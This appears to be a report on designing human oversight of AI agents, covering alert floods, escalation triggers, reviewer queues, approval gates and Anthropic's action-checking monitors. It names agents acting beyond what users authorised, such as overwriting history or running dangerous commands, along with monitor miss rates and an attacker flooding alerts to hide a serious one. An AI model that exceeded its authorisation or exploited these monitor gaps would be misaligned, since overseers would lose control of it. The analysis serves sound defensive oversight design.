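- **Priorities:** about 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low.

Both documents put the maximum manageable long-term rate at about 12 alarms an hour, according to Chemical Engineering. Emerson, another maker of control systems, gives the same limit for the average in a table of typical targets and recommends action above 18 an hour. These limits apply to each operator, so a plant cannot meet them by averaging over the whole site.

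IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, a lower threshold that keeps the flood status from switching on and off when the rate hovers around ten. Emerson's target is for the system to be in flood less than 1% of the time.

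Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, an unsigned web page, lists some of the techniques plants use to control alarm floods. The system can group related alarms, show which alarm in a group came first, and hide a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement is active. It can also suppress alarms from equipment that is out of service. Shelving lets an operator silence an alarm temporarily.

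IChemE says an alarm indicates a problem that requires operator action, and this definition is the most useful idea for AI oversight. A message such as "the agent has finished checking the order" requires no action, so it belongs in a log. Priorities also transfer well, provided that they reflect the severity of the harm and the time left to prevent it. If the overseer gets 209 alerts a day, about ten should have high priority.

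The numerical limits transfer less well. According to Chemical Engineering, they come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. They also concern alarms that mostly start when a measurement crosses a set threshold. An alert about an AI agent may require someone to read a conversation and judge whether the agent has misled a customer. At ten minutes per case, one person could review only six alerts an hour, so a limit of 12 an hour would be too high.

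The hourly alert rate also depends on the reviewer's working hours. Spread over 24 hours, 209 alerts come to about nine an hour, which is below the limit of 12. If the shop's only reviewer works an eight-hour day, they come to 26 an hour. Because 96% of the alerts are false and the hourly rate doesn't measure this, an AI system needs a target for the share of alerts that are real as well as for the rate.

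Suppressing alerts carries an extra risk with AI agents, because fifty similar alerts may mean that someone has found a trick that works on every agent, whereas in a plant they may all follow from one failed pump. It is safer to combine repeated alerts than to discard them, using one entry that shows the number of cases and lets the overseer open them. An attacker might also set off many harmless alerts to hide a serious one, so the system should record any alerts it automatically drops during a flood.

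### What should trigger an escalation

An alert draws someone's attention to an action, while an escalation passes the case to a person who can decide it. An ITmedia article (2026) based on advice from the research firm Gartner lists five triggers for involving a person. The table applies them to the refund agent. The assessment of their weaknesses in the last column is not from the article.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
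|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty** | The agent cannot tell which order a complaint is about | Errors the agent makes with confidence |
| **Policy** | The complaint mentions an injury or legal action | Cases the agent puts in the wrong category |
| **Permission boundary** | The agent tries to close an account | Harm the agent can do within its permissions |
| **Value at stake** | A large refund, or an export of many customer records | Small actions that add up |
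| **Random sampling** | One in every 100 completed refunds | Most individual errors |

Of the five triggers, only uncertainty has to rely on the agent or a model judging its own work. Ordinary software can and should check the amount, the permissions and the random sample without the agent's help, because an agent that has misunderstood a case may fail to escalate it. A policy trigger applies even if the agent is very confident. An attempt to cross a permission boundary deserves review even if the software blocked it, because the attempt suggests that something has gone wrong.

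Random sampling can reveal errors that the other triggers would miss and show whether the error rate is changing, but it is a poor way to stop a particular harm. If 10 of a day's 10,000 actions are harmful, a 1% sample of 100 actions has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Over 30 such days, the chance rises to about 95%.

ITmedia also distinguishes four points when a person can step in. The agent can wait for consent before acting, or pause partway through when it is unsure. A person can review a finished output, such as a draft reply, before it reaches a customer or another system. This works only if the system can hold the output back. A person can also review a sample of completed work.

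Every trigger adds to somebody's workload. Before introducing a new one, the designer should run it on past cases, count the escalations it would have produced and add that number to the total from existing triggers, because the same few people will probably handle them all.

### How many systems one person can serve

Researchers who study the control of several robots use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it requires help. While one system works alone, the person can attend to others, so

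fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each system works for 58 minutes and then needs a person for two minutes, the fan-out is 58 / 2 + 1 = 30. With 30 systems, the person would be busy every minute of the hour.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that requests arrive one after another at perfect intervals. Real requests sometimes arrive together and have to wait. A simple queueing model covers one person who answers requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If s is the average time per request and u is the share of the person's time that requests take up, then

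average wait = s × u / (1 − u).

Suppose one person handles requests from 20 systems, each system makes one request an hour, and a request takes two minutes on average. The person is busy for 40 minutes an hour, so u is 2/3 and the average wait is 4 minutes. If each system makes 40% more requests, or 1.4 an hour, u rises to 56/60 and the average wait rises to 28 minutes, seven times as long. At 1.5 requests an hour, the person has no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

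Some requests also wait much longer than the average. In the first case, about one in eight waits more than ten minutes. If harm can occur after five minutes, an average wait of four minutes does not prevent it, so the system needs a safe way to wait or a separate queue for urgent cases.

The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate while others wait, which is realistic for agents that go on with other tasks. If each of the 20 systems instead stops until it gets an answer, it cannot make further requests in the meantime, and the average wait in the busier case is about 5 minutes instead of 28. Work is still lost, because each system is idle for about 14% of the time.

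The interface affects how long each request takes to handle, and therefore how long other requests wait. If the person needs an extra minute to find out which system is asking and why, a two-minute request takes three minutes, and 20 requests fill the whole hour. Cutting the two minutes by 30 seconds would instead reduce the average wait from 4 minutes to 1.5. An escalated case should therefore arrive with the information the person needs to decide it.

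Sharing a queue also shortens waits. If two people together serve 40 systems, each making one request an hour, the average wait is 1.6 minutes, compared with 4 minutes if each person serves a fixed group of 20. This advantage shrinks if people take longer to handle requests from systems they don't know.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistance agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

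According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

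The delays affected people who were not using the service. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. It also reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. It counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve manually, which fits Waymo's percentage.

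Waymo could have so many cars per remote agent because the agents do not watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents respond to requests and that a car can reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. If each request took two minutes, the agents would be fully occupied once each car averaged 0.7 requests an hour. This is only an illustration, since the numbers of agents and cars on the road were different on the day of the outage, and requests may take much less than two minutes.

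Nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote operators help their cars, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The sequence of events fits a queue that works well until it nears its limit and then slows sharply, but it would also fit a sudden rise in requests caused by something else, such as darkness or heavier traffic.

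The outage did, however, break the queueing model's assumption that requests are independent, because a power failure makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. Staffing for the average load cannot prevent this kind of backlog. The cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing the gridlock might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. An operator would need a map that shows which cars are blocking others, because a list sorted by waiting time would not show this.

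Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The two are hard to separate, because the rule for when a car asks for confirmation is partly a software setting. Waymo says it chose that rule out of caution early in its operations. With few cars, an unnecessary question takes a few seconds of an agent's time. During a backlog, it also delays every request behind it, so each false alert causes more delay just when false alerts are most frequent.

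Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having no power. Marking a region lets someone deal with the common cause once, so fewer cars need to send requests. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had created a triage system. These changes fit the problem, but Waymo declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase capacity, so it is hard to judge how the service would cope with a larger outage.

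Remote agents can also be wrong, so faster answers alone are not enough. The senator's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

### When there are too many agents to watch

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors the AI agents that do research and engineering inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

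People cannot continuously watch agents on this scale. A billion decisions a month is about 45 an hour for each agent, so a person who spent two minutes on each decision could not keep up with a single agent. Having people answer agents' requests would not work at the usual rate either. If each agent made one request an hour and each person served 20 agents, Anthropic would need 1,500 people on duty at all times. A team of ten, each answering 20 requests an hour, could serve 30,000 agents only if each agent made a request about once every 150 hours.

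People could still review blocked actions individually. One in 47,000 is about 21,000 a month, or roughly 700 a day. At two minutes each, that is about 23 hours of work a day, which a small team could manage. Even if every block was a false alarm, the monitor wrongly blocked only about 0.002% of actions. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate that looked good in the shop, it would have blocked about a million harmless actions that month. But we can't tell from the block rate how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

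A second monitor examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. If each flagged transcript took ten minutes to read, covering them all would require more than 400 full-time staff. People see only one flagged transcript in 2,000, so their oversight depends heavily on how well the software ranks them.

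Reviewers can check the ranking by reading a random sample of the transcripts that nobody escalated. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious, but in 100,000 transcripts a week that could still mean up to 1,000 serious cases. They would do better to take part of the sample from transcripts that only just missed escalation, where mistakes are most likely, and a smaller random sample from the rest in case the ranking consistently misses some kinds of serious case.

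Some problems are visible only across many agents. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate threats. Gaube and colleagues describe a systemic layer of oversight that often uses data collected over days or weeks, and warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact. An interface for systemic oversight could show how often the monitor blocks each kind of action, compare this with previous weeks, and mark groups of agents whose behaviour has changed. The overseer should be able to open the transcripts behind an unusual figure and pause the whole group, because stopping thousands of agents one at a time would take too long.

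## Approval before the system acts

An approval gate makes the system wait for a person's consent before it acts. No organization could have people approve a billion decisions a month, but a shop can have them approve its large refunds, and many software developers approve a coding agent's commands one at a time. A gate stops an error only if the person approving the action notices it, and recent evidence suggests that people often miss errors.

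### From proposal to decision

For the 5,000-euro sofa refund, the sequence could run as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The agent names the action, its target and its details, such as the order, the amount and the account.
2. **Hold.** The payment software stores the request without acting on it.
3. **Review.** An employee sees the target, its present state, the exact change and the agent's reason.
4. **Decision.** The employee approves, edits or rejects the request, or lets it expire.
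5. **Execution.** The software carries out exactly what the employee approved, and records who decided and when.

The agent must not be able to bypass the hold, so it must have no other way to make the payment and no way to approve its own request. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because it can misinterpret the instruction or lose track of it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, describes a workflow that pauses for approval and can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

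Designers can easily forget to show the current state of what an action would change. A refund of 5,000 euros looks reasonable if the screen doesn't show that a colleague refunded the same order yesterday. The state can also change while the request waits, so the software should check it again just before the payment and request approval again if it has changed.

A script's name, such as "cleanup.py", does not reveal what will change when an agent runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates the script's contents, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. A human reviewer also needs to see the script's contents and the full chain of commands.

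If the only choices are yes and no, a reviewer who finds a small mistake has to reject the whole action or let the mistake through. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for working with agents that browse the web and run code. At its approval gates, users could only approve or refuse an action, and four of the 12 people who tried the prototype asked for a third option.

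Requests also need a rule for when nobody answers. In Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims, the approver gets a reminder after four hours, the case goes to a manager after 24 hours, and the request expires after seven days. Expiry must not count as consent, but it also has a downside, since a customer may have waited a week for nothing. The interface should list expired requests separately from rejected ones, because nobody has made a decision about the expired ones.

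The same sample code records little about each decision. For an approval, it stores a name and a time, but the reason is always the fixed text "Expense approved". For a rejection, it stores a reason but no name. A developer could easily store the reviewer's name and reason for every decision, along with the information that was on the screen.

### What one approval covers

A person can approve a single action, a plan, a whole session or a class of actions.

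| Scope | Example for the refund agent | What the person can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One action** | "Pay 5,000 euros to the account ending 4471" | The exact target and amount | Frequent requests wear down attention |
| **A plan** | "Check the order, confirm the return, refund the price" | The goal, and whether a step is missing | The agent chooses some details later |
| **A session** | "Handle this afternoon's complaints without asking" | Whether the agent is good enough at this kind of work | Covers actions that nobody foresaw |
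| **A standing rule** | "Refunds up to 140 euros need no consent" | The kind of action and its limits | May allow more than its author realises |

Under a session approval or a standing rule, the agent takes the covered actions without waiting for anyone, so the person is on the loop for those actions. Setting and revising a standing rule is anticipatory oversight.

Standing rules are safest when they are narrow. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before opening any other. In Claude Code, a rule that allows one code-formatting tool is similarly narrow, but a rule that allows any Python program is broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in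 Claude Code* (2026), and many of these rules were broad. Before saving a rule, the interface could show the user what the rule would have allowed in the past month.

A system can also treat an approval as covering more than the person meant. Most of the dangerous actions that Anthropic's checker missed were ones it had identified as dangerous but wrongly classed as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An approval screen should therefore state what the approval covers, for instance "this payment only".

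### How often people approve

Most published figures on how people use these gates come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to an undated engineering post, and 97% according to the August 2026 announcement. By contrast, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If the refund agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its requests. Plans also depend more on taste than single commands do. Seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited plans to add their own preferences, which has little to do with catching errors.

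The number of people who avoid the prompts altogether is better evidence of how users experience them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

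The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but most turns still ran without interruption. The reasons people interrupted matter more. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason shows that users were catching dangerous actions. If automatic approval also lets the agent do more in each turn, interruptions per action may not have risen.

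Anthropic has also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

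These figures are alarming but need some caution. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more attentive. Anthropic published the result to justify making its automatic checker the default in place of manual approval. It does not explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared, so the decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers.

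If the refund shop's reviewers caught 13.6% of errors instead of 70%, the break-even amount for asking for approval would rise from about 143 euros to about 735 euros. If they caught only 5%, it would be 2,000 euros.

### Approving plans and sharing the work

People seem to pay closer attention to plans than to commands, but independent evidence suggests that they are poor at recognising bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and its actions were simulated. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. Those who checked steps could let the agent proceed, send it written feedback or choose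 a different action themselves.

Three of the six plans were sound and three were flawed. Among participants who could not edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted the sound plans to produce a correct result, and about 87% trusted the flawed ones. These participants had a sensitivity close to zero in signal detection theory, meaning they could barely tell sound plans from flawed ones.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers judged plans strictly. One plan they counted as flawed, for paying a credit-card bill, still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The currency plan is a clearer case, because it failed every time unless someone changed it. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The tutorial had explained this type of mistake, yet about 84% of the participants who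 could not edit the plan trusted it.

Editing helped slightly with the currency task, raising correct results from zero to 10–13%. When the plan was already sound, as in a task about setting alarms, editing lowered correct results from 89–95% to 75–82%. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people think critically, much as debugging a program does, but it did not help them judge which plans to trust.

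Checking each step helped when the mistake appeared only during the work. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Users could not have caught this error when approving the plan, because the agent had not yet chosen the itinerary. Even with step-by-step checks, only 22–23% of results were correct, compared with 3–6% without them.

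Across all six tasks, people who could edit the plan and check the steps got 56% right, while the agent alone got 54%, which was not a significant difference. They also reported a higher mental load. The participants were crowdworkers doing invented errands for a bonus of 5 pence per good plan or correct result, so people spending their own money might do better. But a stronger agent would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the remaining ones harder to notice.

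Magentic-UI produced more encouraging figures, but they measure something different, which is how much a simulated user's help improves task completion. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and work with files. Working alone, it completed 30.3%. With a simulated user, a language model that had notes on how to solve each task, it completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. With a simulated user that had a stronger model but no notes, it completed 42.6%.

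The experiment shows how much a little good advice can help an agent. It doesn't show that people would give good advice or spot mistakes, since a simulated user doesn't get bored or distracted. The simulated user with the notes also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent produced none.

The real people in the study were less reliable. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium ticket prices on an unofficial website, which "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that one of six recipes was missing and accepted the list. This is sensible enough when the stakes are low, but it shows that people can notice an error and still not act on it. An approval screen could help by making it as easy to correct the agent as to approve its action.

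### Asking less often

The most direct remedy for prompt fatigue is to ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. Magentic-UI sorts types of action in advance by whether they can be undone. It asks before any that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but not before those that never are, such as scrolling. Clicking a button may or may not have lasting effects, so a language model decides whether each click needs the user's approval.

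Participants mostly agreed with this principle, though not with every prompt. Six of the 12 thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments. Two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary. Designers could accommodate them with a setting that adds prompts but cannot remove the ones for irreversible actions.

Such a policy could greatly reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's February data on agents that other companies had built with its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and it often could not distinguish real actions from those that were part of a test. Reversible actions can also do serious damage before anyone reverses them.

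Automatic pre-screening goes further by letting software decide most cases. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that cannot change anything run without a check, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review later. A language model examines the rest. It first makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides instead.

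In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. They missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the checker may be a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully, and should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

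The checker did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the software checker had both needed to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed (5%), although they caught 13.6% overall. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the checker's. Apparently, the commands that the checker missed were also harder for people to catch.

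Anthropic's evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

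None of this measures how people perform when software shows them only a few doubtful cases. They might be much more attentive than testers who had already clicked through 50 routine prompts. But they might also assume the software has already caught anything serious.

### Making each review count

Adding a second human reviewer, as EU law requires for some biometric systems, cannot make up for inattention. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%. Unless the harm is severe, the second salary is probably better spent on improving the first reviewer's screen or reducing the number of requests.

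Batching reduces interruptions without reducing the number of decisions. Two of Magentic-UI's users preferred to answer several questions at once. This works well for clarifying questions, such as which size and colour a customer wants. Batching approvals is riskier because an "approve all" button makes it easy to skim the list and miss one bad refund among 30 good ones. The refund screen could group small refunds of the same kind, mark any that differ from the others, and keep large refunds out of the group.

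Another approach, often called cognitive forcing, makes reviewers think before they see the system's answer. For a large refund, the screen could first show the complaint and the order, ask the employee to enter an amount, and then reveal the agent's proposal. If the two amounts differ, the employee has to look again. Baum and Laux suggest something similar for people who both approve outputs and oversee the system, which is to show them where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They argue for this but present no data.

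In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants who could edit the plans deleted, added or split steps more than 700 times and still trusted the wrong plans, so more effort does not necessarily mean better judgment. Useful friction would have to make people compare the proposal with something outside it, such as the original order. Having to type "I confirm" or wait five seconds would only slow them down. Even well-designed friction takes time, so the shop should reserve it for the few refunds where a mistake would be expensive. If employees faced it 50 times a day, they would presumably learn to enter any number that got them to the next screen.

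### Whether a routine gate is oversight

Baum and Laux do not count routine approval as oversight. In their view, an overseer must be prepared for the role and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risk. Clicking "approve" every time does not do that, even if the system cannot act without the click.

Baum and Laux see the same problem in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers often take this to mean that a person must take part in the decision. A person who rubber-stamps the output might satisfy that wording. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared overseer who intervenes only when necessary may protect people better.

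One reply is that even a careless approval has some value. It delays the action, which gives a colleague or a customer time to notice a mistake, and it leaves a record for any later investigation. It also names the person who made the decision, so the customer can hold them to account, and they may take more care as a result.

The last of these benefits depends on what the named person can do. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the AI adviser Dan Leiva recommends naming someone responsible for the decision, but adds that this person needs the authority to object and must not suffer for doing so. Otherwise, naming someone mainly determines who gets blamed. Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility implies that this blame would be unfair if the employee had only four seconds per refund.

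Software can also provide most of these benefits without asking anyone to click. The shop could hold every large refund for an hour, log it automatically, and name the manager who set the limit as the person responsible for it. The reply therefore shows that a routine gate has some benefit, but not that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. If Anthropic's testers are typical, one drawback is that people have less attention left for the one request that matters.

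This is a reason to doubt AESIA's advice that a person should usually validate every action of a high-risk system. Anthropic opposes such requirements, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit commercially from looser rules, but the university study by He and colleagues also found that asking people to check did not reliably improve the outcome.

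Sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person who approves each action. For these cases, Baum and Laux recommend adding someone who takes no part in the individual approvals and reviews the overall pattern. In the shop, a supervisor could find in the week's approvals that an employee had approved 400 small refunds without changing one. If a sample of them were correct, the supervisor could replace the approval prompts for small refunds with a standing rule, leaving the employee more time for the large ones.

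## Stopping, correcting and taking over

An approval gate can stop an action only before it happens. Reviewers miss errors at the gate, and many actions never pass through one, so the overseer also needs controls for a system that is already running. In the refund shop, these controls range from leaving a note on a wrong refund to taking the agent out of service.

### Nine controls in order of strength

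The table orders the controls roughly by how much of the system's work they affect.

| Control | What it changes | How fast it acts | What it can leave half done | When risk and autonomy call for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotate** | Only the record | When someone reads the note | The error itself | Low risk, or later review of any system |
| **Correct one output** | One proposal or result | At once, if nobody has used the output yet | The same error in other cases | Any risk, where a person sees single outputs |
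| **Undo** | One completed action | Seconds for a database entry, days for a bank transfer | Effects outside the shop's own records | Low or medium risk, once the system acts by default |
| **Redirect** | The goal or plan of the current task | At the agent's next step, if it follows the instruction | Steps taken under the old plan | Low or medium risk, in tasks with many steps |
| **Narrow permissions** | What the system can do from now on | At its next attempt | Tasks that relied on the lost permission | Medium or high risk, where the system acts alone within limits |
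| **Pause** | Whether new actions start | After the current action | Open tasks and waiting customers | Medium or high risk, once the system acts by default |
| **Hand over** | Who does the work | Seconds in a car, minutes for a complaint | Whatever the person has not yet understood | High risk, where the work cannot wait |
| **Stop** | Whether the current run continues at all | As fast as the system can reach a safe state | Requests already sent and steps not yet taken | Any system that acts without consent for each action |
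| **Withdraw from service** | Whether anyone can use the system | Hours or days, because people must take over its work | The whole backlog | Repeated or serious faults, at any level of autonomy |

The overseer should usually choose the weakest control that ends the harm in time, because a stronger one may use more resources or have worse side effects. ISO counts both against a control, and treats it as effective only if the side effects are acceptable. If one refund is wrong, an employee can correct it. If ten refunds share the same error, correcting them does not prevent an eleventh, so the employee should pause the agent. Pausing is also a sensible first response when nobody knows yet what is wrong, provided that waiting does no harm.

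A correction has to change what happens next. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The tool must let the physician change the result, and the changed result must take effect. If an employee lowers a refund from 500 to 50 euros but the new figure is recorded only in the agent's notes, the employee has not corrected the refund.

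Redirecting the agent also differs from narrowing its permissions. The agent can misread or lose track of an instruction such as "Don't refund damaged goods today", but the same limit set in the payment software blocks those refunds whatever the agent does. Where the harm is serious, the interface should offer a way to set the limit in the software.

Stopping an agent at the wrong point in a task can create new errors. A refund involves paying the customer, marking the order as refunded and sending a confirmation. If an employee stops the agent after the payment but before the order is marked, a colleague may pay the customer again. ISO uses the term "atomic operation" for one that happens completely or not at all. The shop could combine requesting the payment and marking the order into one atomic operation if both happen in its own software, but it could not include steps that happen at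 the bank or in the customer's mailbox. After a stop, the screen should therefore list every unfinished step.

Withdrawal is for faults that the overseer cannot repair while the system runs. The recruitment group in the report by Langer and colleagues described interventions ranging from alerting a decision maker or redoing a task to retraining the model or redesigning the system. Retraining can take weeks, so the shop needs a way to handle refunds without the agent in the meantime.

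Liu and Xu would divide authority by risk alone. An AI system could decide low-risk routine matters by itself, a person would have to supervise moderate-risk ones, and in high-risk work such as surgery, a person would decide and the system would only provide support. This is a reasonable default when a person has time to decide, but some dangerous situations develop too fast for a person's final decision to protect anyone.

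### The time budget

For an intervention to prevent a harm, the overseer has to notice the fault, understand it and decide what to do, and the control then has to take effect. All of this must fit into the time to harm:

noticing + understanding + deciding + taking effect < time to harm.

Suppose the payment software shows an alert about a refund and sends the money to the bank 30 seconds later, after which nobody can recall it. An employee takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to understand that the refund is going to the wrong account and 10 to decide to hold it. The software takes another 5 seconds to apply the hold. The hold comes after 40 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late, so even a careful employee cannot be the safeguard here.

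A better screen would help only a little. If it cut the time for understanding from 20 seconds to 8, the total would be 28 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds to spare. That assumes the employee is already at the screen and has no other alerts.

The employee could also hold the payment first and examine it later. Without the 20 seconds for understanding, the response takes 20 seconds and fits the time budget. This is reasonable because releasing a held payment is easy. But if the employee holds every flagged payment before looking at it, software could place the holds faster.

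The payment software should therefore hold flagged refunds automatically until someone approves or rejects them. The person is then in the loop for those refunds, and a slow answer delays a refund but does not lose the money. Some systems cannot just hold an action, because a moving car or a running insulin pump continues to affect people while it waits. Such a system has to enter a safe state by itself before the overseer takes over.

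Other harms build up gradually. If an agent wrongly deletes two emails a second and the whole response takes 40 seconds, it deletes 80 emails before it stops. A designer can also use the response time to set a speed limit. If the owner could tolerate losing 10 emails, the agent should delete no more than one every 4 seconds.

### How quickly drivers take over

Much of the evidence on how quickly people can take control comes from automated driving. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may watch a video but has to take over when the car reaches a situation it can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers from these cars and from less and more automated ones. Almost all the studies used driving simulators.

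Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were also faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or absent. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. An overseer of AI agents who is reading another case is doing a visual task, so an urgent request should come with a sound. Overseers should also practise takeovers before they need them.

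*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. These are apparently the same 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected. Drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds, near the fast end of the range, but took about 20 seconds when they had a 60-second countdown.

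Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In a review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A fast takeover therefore doesn't show that the driver had enough time. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with too little time tend to overreact and perform worse.

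Takeover times are also right-skewed, which means that most drivers are fairly quick but some need far longer than the average. In the experiment with the countdown, the mean was 19.8 seconds and the standard deviation was 9.3. If the times followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, about one driver in eight took more than 30 seconds. A 30-second limit would be too short for those drivers, even though it is well above the average.

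Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the 2019 analysis, similarly warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have needed much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that the analysis covered how soon drivers took over, not how well. Liang and colleagues count the takeover as complete when the driver first consciously steers or brakes, so a driver who swerves into the next lane after two seconds is recorded as having taken over quickly.

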